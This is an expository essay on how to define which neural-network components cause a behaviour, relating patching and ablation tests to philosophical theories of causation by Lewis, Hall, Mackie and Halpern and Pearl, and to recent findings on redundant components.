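Definition 4 restates the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues for yes-or-no behaviours. The table applies all five definitions to an OR pair, an AND pair, a two-out-of-three majority, and a main component with an ideal backup that stays inactive until the main component fails.

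| Definition | OR pair | AND pair | Two out of three | Main component | Its backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Necessary alone | neither | both | none | no | no |
| 2. Sufficient alone | both | neither | none | yes | no |
| 3. Either one | both | both | none | yes | no |
| 4. Necessary after other removals | both | both | all | yes | yes |
| 5. In a minimal sufficient set | both | both | all | yes | in isolation only |

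Definition 3 finds every member of both gates, but like the two tests it combines, it misses the majority and the backup. The last cell depends on what "sufficient" means, because an ideal backup passes an isolation test but fails a restoration test.

If sufficiency means isolation, definitions 4 and 5 pick out the same components in any monotone network. Suppose v belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Removing everything outside the set leaves the behaviour intact, but also removing v destroys it, so v has become necessary. Conversely, suppose v becomes necessary after some removals. The components still in place, including v, are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient set. That set must include v, because otherwise the behaviour would survive without v.

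The two definitions can disagree when components cancel each other. In the toy circuit where one component carries the right answer and two others carry cancelling copies of an irrelevant signal, removing either copy breaks the output. Definition 4 therefore includes both copies, but definition 5 leaves them out because the first component is sufficient alone.

### Lewis, Hall and the rock-throwers

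Philosophers argued over these cases long before anyone patched a neural network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the best-known counterfactual theory of causation is David Lewis's, published in 1973. In this theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events did occur, only the second condition is informative, and it amounts to a noising test.

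Mueller argues that interpretability research takes this theory for granted, and illustrates a problem with it using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw.

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall discusses a version, known as preemption, in which Suzy throws a split second earlier and her rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is clearly a cause and Billy's isn't, yet *De Facto Dependence* points out that the two throws seem equivalent. The bottle stays intact if neither of them throws and breaks if either throws alone. The throws therefore have the truth table of an OR gate whether or not the rocks arrive together. To tell which throw was a cause, we need to know what happened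 between the throws and the shattering.

Lewis's theory can use such information because it counts C as a cause of E if a chain of dependent events connects them. Hall illustrates this with a diagram of neurons. Neuron c excites d, which excites e, and c also silences b, which would otherwise have excited e. Without c, e would still fire because b would excite it. But e depends on d, because c still silences b when only d is removed. Since d depends on c, a chain of dependence connects c to e.

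Path patching uses the same idea in a transformer. If a researcher removes a name mover's output only on its direct route to the logits, the backup heads still receive that output and do not compensate, so the margin falls. This let Wang and colleagues identify the name movers even though removing all three had little effect.

The chain doesn't solve the case of the two rocks, because Billy's rock is in the air until the bottle breaks and could break it if Suzy's failed at any point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that doubts about preemption later led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

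Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in Lewis's sense, and the other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another. An event can depend on another event that did not help to produce it. For example, suppose Suzy flies a bomber and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing physically connects the two.

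This is an AND gate, since the bombing needs both Suzy's flight and Billy's shot. Noising finds both, so it doesn't distinguish a component that supplies the answer from one that stops something else from spoiling it. The S-inhibition heads are more like Billy than Suzy, because they steer the name movers away from "John".

### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. The short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, but the others would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie calls such a cause an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which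 is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an inus condition for short.

If ABC, DEF and GHI are all the minimal sufficient conditions for the fire, then the fire occurs exactly when

(A AND B AND C) OR (D AND E AND F) OR (G AND H AND I).

This is an OR of ANDs, so it covers both gates. Any monotone behaviour can be written this way, because it occurs exactly when at least one minimal sufficient set is complete. In the idealised indirect-object circuit, the brackets are the four smallest sets that can produce "Mary". The S-inhibition heads appear in all four. Like the short circuit, each of the other groups is an indispensable part of some brackets and absent from others.

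Mackie writes the general form as (A AND X) OR Y, where X stands for whatever A needs and Y for the alternatives. A pure OR has no X, a pure AND has no Y, and a component that determines the behaviour alone has neither. Mackie calls A "at least an inus condition" in all these cases. For a monotone behaviour, being at least an inus condition is the same as meeting definition 5.

Lawyers have a similar test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls it perhaps the best worked-out approach to causality in the legal literature.

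Mackie allows that another condition could take A's place beside X, so Strevens (2007) states the theory with "non-redundant" instead of "necessary". The difference matters for networks because one head may be able to take the place of another of the same type.

For A to have caused a particular event, Mackie also requires that A and X were both present and that every alternative without A was absent. The second requirement excludes the simultaneous OR. For example, when two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at once, neither bullet meets it. Mackie accepts this result because we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, but he allows us to extend the word "cause" to such cases, as Definition 5 does.

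Mackie also treats every causal claim as relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause has to make a difference. Radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. In patching, the pair of prompts determines the field, and whatever the two runs share is part of the background.

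### Halpern and Pearl's contingencies

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl keep Lewis's idea of dependence but allow changes to the rest of the situation before testing for it. Suppose two fires approach a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The loss doesn't depend on A as things stand, but it would if nobody had started B. Allowing any change would also count B as a cause, because the loss would depend on B if nobody had started A. Halpern and Pearl therefore exclude changes that interfere with the actual causal process.

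Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the rule so that a contingency may freeze other variables only at their actual values. Halpern's model of the rock-throwers has a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, which matches the formula for the ideal backup, B = x AND NOT A. If we freeze Billy's miss and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of frozen variables makes Billy's throw a cause. Gong and colleagues applied the same idea to real heads when they held the backups at their normal outputs while removing the name movers.

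Halpern also considers a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and a dropped match. If the fire needs both, each is a cause. If either is enough, each is still a cause under the two older versions of the definition, but the 2015 version counts only the pair as a cause and each member as part of one. For components that work in parallel, freezing the others changes nothing, so a cause in the 2015 sense is a minimal breaking set.

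| Definition | OR pair | AND pair | Two out of three | Main component | Its backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mackie, for a particular event | neither | both | none | yes | no |
| Halpern and Pearl, older versions | both | both | all | yes | no |
| Halpern's 2015 version | only together | both | any two together | yes | no |

None of these definitions counts the silent backup, but definition 4 does, because it covers what the network could use to produce the answer. The philosophers want to know what produced a particular outcome, and a silent backup had no part in it. You need to know about the backup to remove a capability from a model, but not to explain one of the model's answers.

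Contingencies can also make too many things count as causes. Halpern describes an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. But if the left track were blocked, the arrival would depend on the switch. Definition 4 would therefore count a component that only selects between two equally good routes. The 2015 version avoids this result when the model has variables for blocked tracks, but not when it has variables for which track the train took. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is general, because counterfactual accounts handle redundancy and preemption with a strategy that gives wrong results for switches.

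A truth table may not contain enough information to settle the matter. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This is again an OR with both inputs present. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, although they may well call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern concludes from cases like these that causality involves more than the equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. Patching experiments have no such theory, but the choice of replacement value plays a similar role because it determines what counts as a component's absence.

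### What single patches miss

In a July 2024 paper, Mueller argues that single ablations systematically miss redundant components. This is worse than missing components at random, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A list of components found by ablation would then under-represent the more redundantly encoded kinds, however many prompts the researcher tried.

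Mueller considers preemption the easier problem because a researcher can remove the components already found and see whether new ones start to matter. When redundant components are all active at once, there is no obvious place to start, and the researcher may have to search over sets of components. Mueller says that ordinary ablation would at least find the main component in a case of preemption, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect backup hides the loss.

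Mueller mainly proposes testing by injection as well as removal. A component counts if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting it causes the behaviour. This resembles definition 3, but besides restoring a component's clean value, Mueller recommends injecting high activations into a component that isn't active. Such an injection could reveal even an ideal backup, whose clean value is empty. But it shows only what the component can do when strongly activated, which may differ from what it does in normal operation. Mueller also recommends varied prompts and metrics, greedy searches over sets, and toy models with both kinds of redundancy built in.

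The choice of outcome matters too, since dependence isn't always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. A component can likewise affect a later component without affecting the output.

Mueller found such components in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An existing circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then searched for components that changed this feature's activation, rather than the model's output, and found detectors for single numbers, series of numbers and increasing series.

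Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. A group of components is simultaneously redundant if its effect is the same whether some or all of the components are active.

Evidence from 2026 narrows this concession but does not overturn it. Redundancy is common when the outcome measured is the model's answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. In 85.5 percent of the cases where removing all 21 heads flipped the answer, removing just one was never enough to flip it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect. But removing single heads still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so a researcher who measured the margin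 could have found the heads one at a time, as Mueller expects when effects add up.

Redundancy on the margin is rarer, but the name movers and their backups are an example. Measurements by Gong and colleagues show redundancy between the two groups but not among the name movers, whose separate effects add up to 0.30, close to their joint effect of 0.28. Because the backups are partly active in the intact model, this case combines simultaneous redundancy and preemption.

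*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) provides the clearest case, a language model whose feed-forward layers compute logical operations. Removing a unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. Removing a whole block did more damage than removing each of its parts separately did in total. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance". The result may not carry over to ordinary architectures.

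*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs of influential neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, both ordinary models, and found no consistent interaction between the neurons in a pair. If interactions explained why single-neuron effects fell short, the size of the interaction and the size of the shortfall should have been strongly correlated across prompts, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18. These results support simple addition as a first approximation, but they are weak evidence against interactions, because with 16 prompts a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6.

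### Why sufficiency doesn't establish necessity

Interpretability papers often use a patching experiment to show that changing a set of components S changes a behaviour, and then describe S as "the" mechanism. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that this description implies S is both necessary and unique. The experiment establishes neither, as the OR pair in the first table illustrates.

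Necessity and uniqueness also require different evidence. A researcher can show that S was necessary on a given prompt by showing that the output would have been different without it, but has to rule out other pathways to show that S is unique. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both noising and denoising as a practical step towards establishing uniqueness, but even a component that passes both tests may not be unique, because every step in a plain chain passes both.

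They place necessity on the third and highest level of the "causal ladder" devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level covers correlations, the second the average effects of interventions, and the third what would have happened in a particular case. They regard claims on the third level as largely unverifiable without further assumptions.

This seems too pessimistic for necessity in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with S removed and read off the result. Mueller, an author of both papers, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks for this reason. But the researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed. With a main component and an ideal backup, the main component is unnecessary if the backup can respond and necessary if the researcher freezes the backup. Both results are correct, so a claim of necessity should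 state what was held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

### Uses for the two simple tests

Each simple test fails as a general definition but is still useful for some practical questions, because they concern exactly what the test measures. Someone who wants to prune a head needs to know what happens when that head is gone and everything else can respond. Noising the head measures this directly, provided the replacement value matches the planned removal. It doesn't matter here that the head would be necessary if its backup were missing. But the result applies only to removing that one head, because heads that are each safe to remove alone may not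 be safe to remove together.

Denoising is better than noising for finding out where the model carries information. If restoring one component in a corrupted run brings back "Mary", and nothing else in the run contains the name, it must have come from that component's output. Noising can't show this, because a component that only keeps the others working may also be necessary. But a component that restores nothing when denoised may still carry information, such as half of what an AND gate needs.

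Tests of sufficiency and necessity are most informative together. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested a direction in the internal activations of an 80-layer language model, using prompts that sometimes make its responses "derail". Strengthening the direction was sufficient to produce the behaviour. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer, because later layers can restore it if only one is changed. They fitted the direction on half of the 100 prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other.

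Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, though it changed the wording of more than 80 percent of the responses. The tested direction is therefore sufficient for the behaviour and necessary for about two thirds of its occurrences. Using only one of the tests would have revealed only part of this result.

### The price of testing sets

Definitions 4 and 5 handle all four cases in the first table, but they require testing sets of components. With n components there are 2^n subsets, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit alone. One experiment can show that a component contributes, but showing that it never does may require testing every combination of the other components.

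An exhaustive test is feasible for small groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested every subset of three groups of neurons, which handle plural endings, the choice between "there is" and "there are", and copying from earlier text. The groups have seven to nine members, so each has between 128 and 512 subsets. The paper ran an isolation test on 100 prompts per group, using only prompts on which the full group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency. The results therefore show how a group works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. The isolation test also can't detect a substitute outside the group.

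Even a complete search may find more than one minimal sufficient set, because any one input of each OR gate is enough, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows. If a behaviour needs at least one component from each of ten pairs, there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets but only ten minimal breaking sets, which are the pairs themselves. For a behaviour with this structure, listing the breaking sets describes the same logic much more briefly.

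Definition 4 can also be too broad. Suppose twenty components each add 1 to a score, another adds 0.1, and the behaviour needs a total of at least 5.05. After a researcher removes fifteen of the large components, the small one becomes necessary, because 5.1 is enough and 5 isn't. It therefore counts as a contributor, although it supplies only 0.5 percent of the original total. Reporting how many other components had to be removed first would distinguish it from a component that is necessary in the intact model.

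*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard for dividing a model's weights into components. It requires every subset that includes the important components to be sufficient for the model's output on a given input. This changes nothing in a monotone network, where adding components never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, but it matters when components cancel. In the toy circuit with two cancelling copies, the component with the right answer is sufficient alone but not with only one of the copies, so the stricter standard classes all three as important. The paper notes that checking every permitted combination would take an intractable number of runs.

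Another option is to choose different components. When many units carry the same feature, no single unit is necessary, but removing the feature's direction from the activations removes the feature from all of them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends this for redundant networks, because tests on single units understate the feature's importance. An OR over many units then becomes a single component that noising can detect. But the researcher has to find the right direction first, and Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction that reliably changes a behaviour may mix several concepts and may not be the only one that works.
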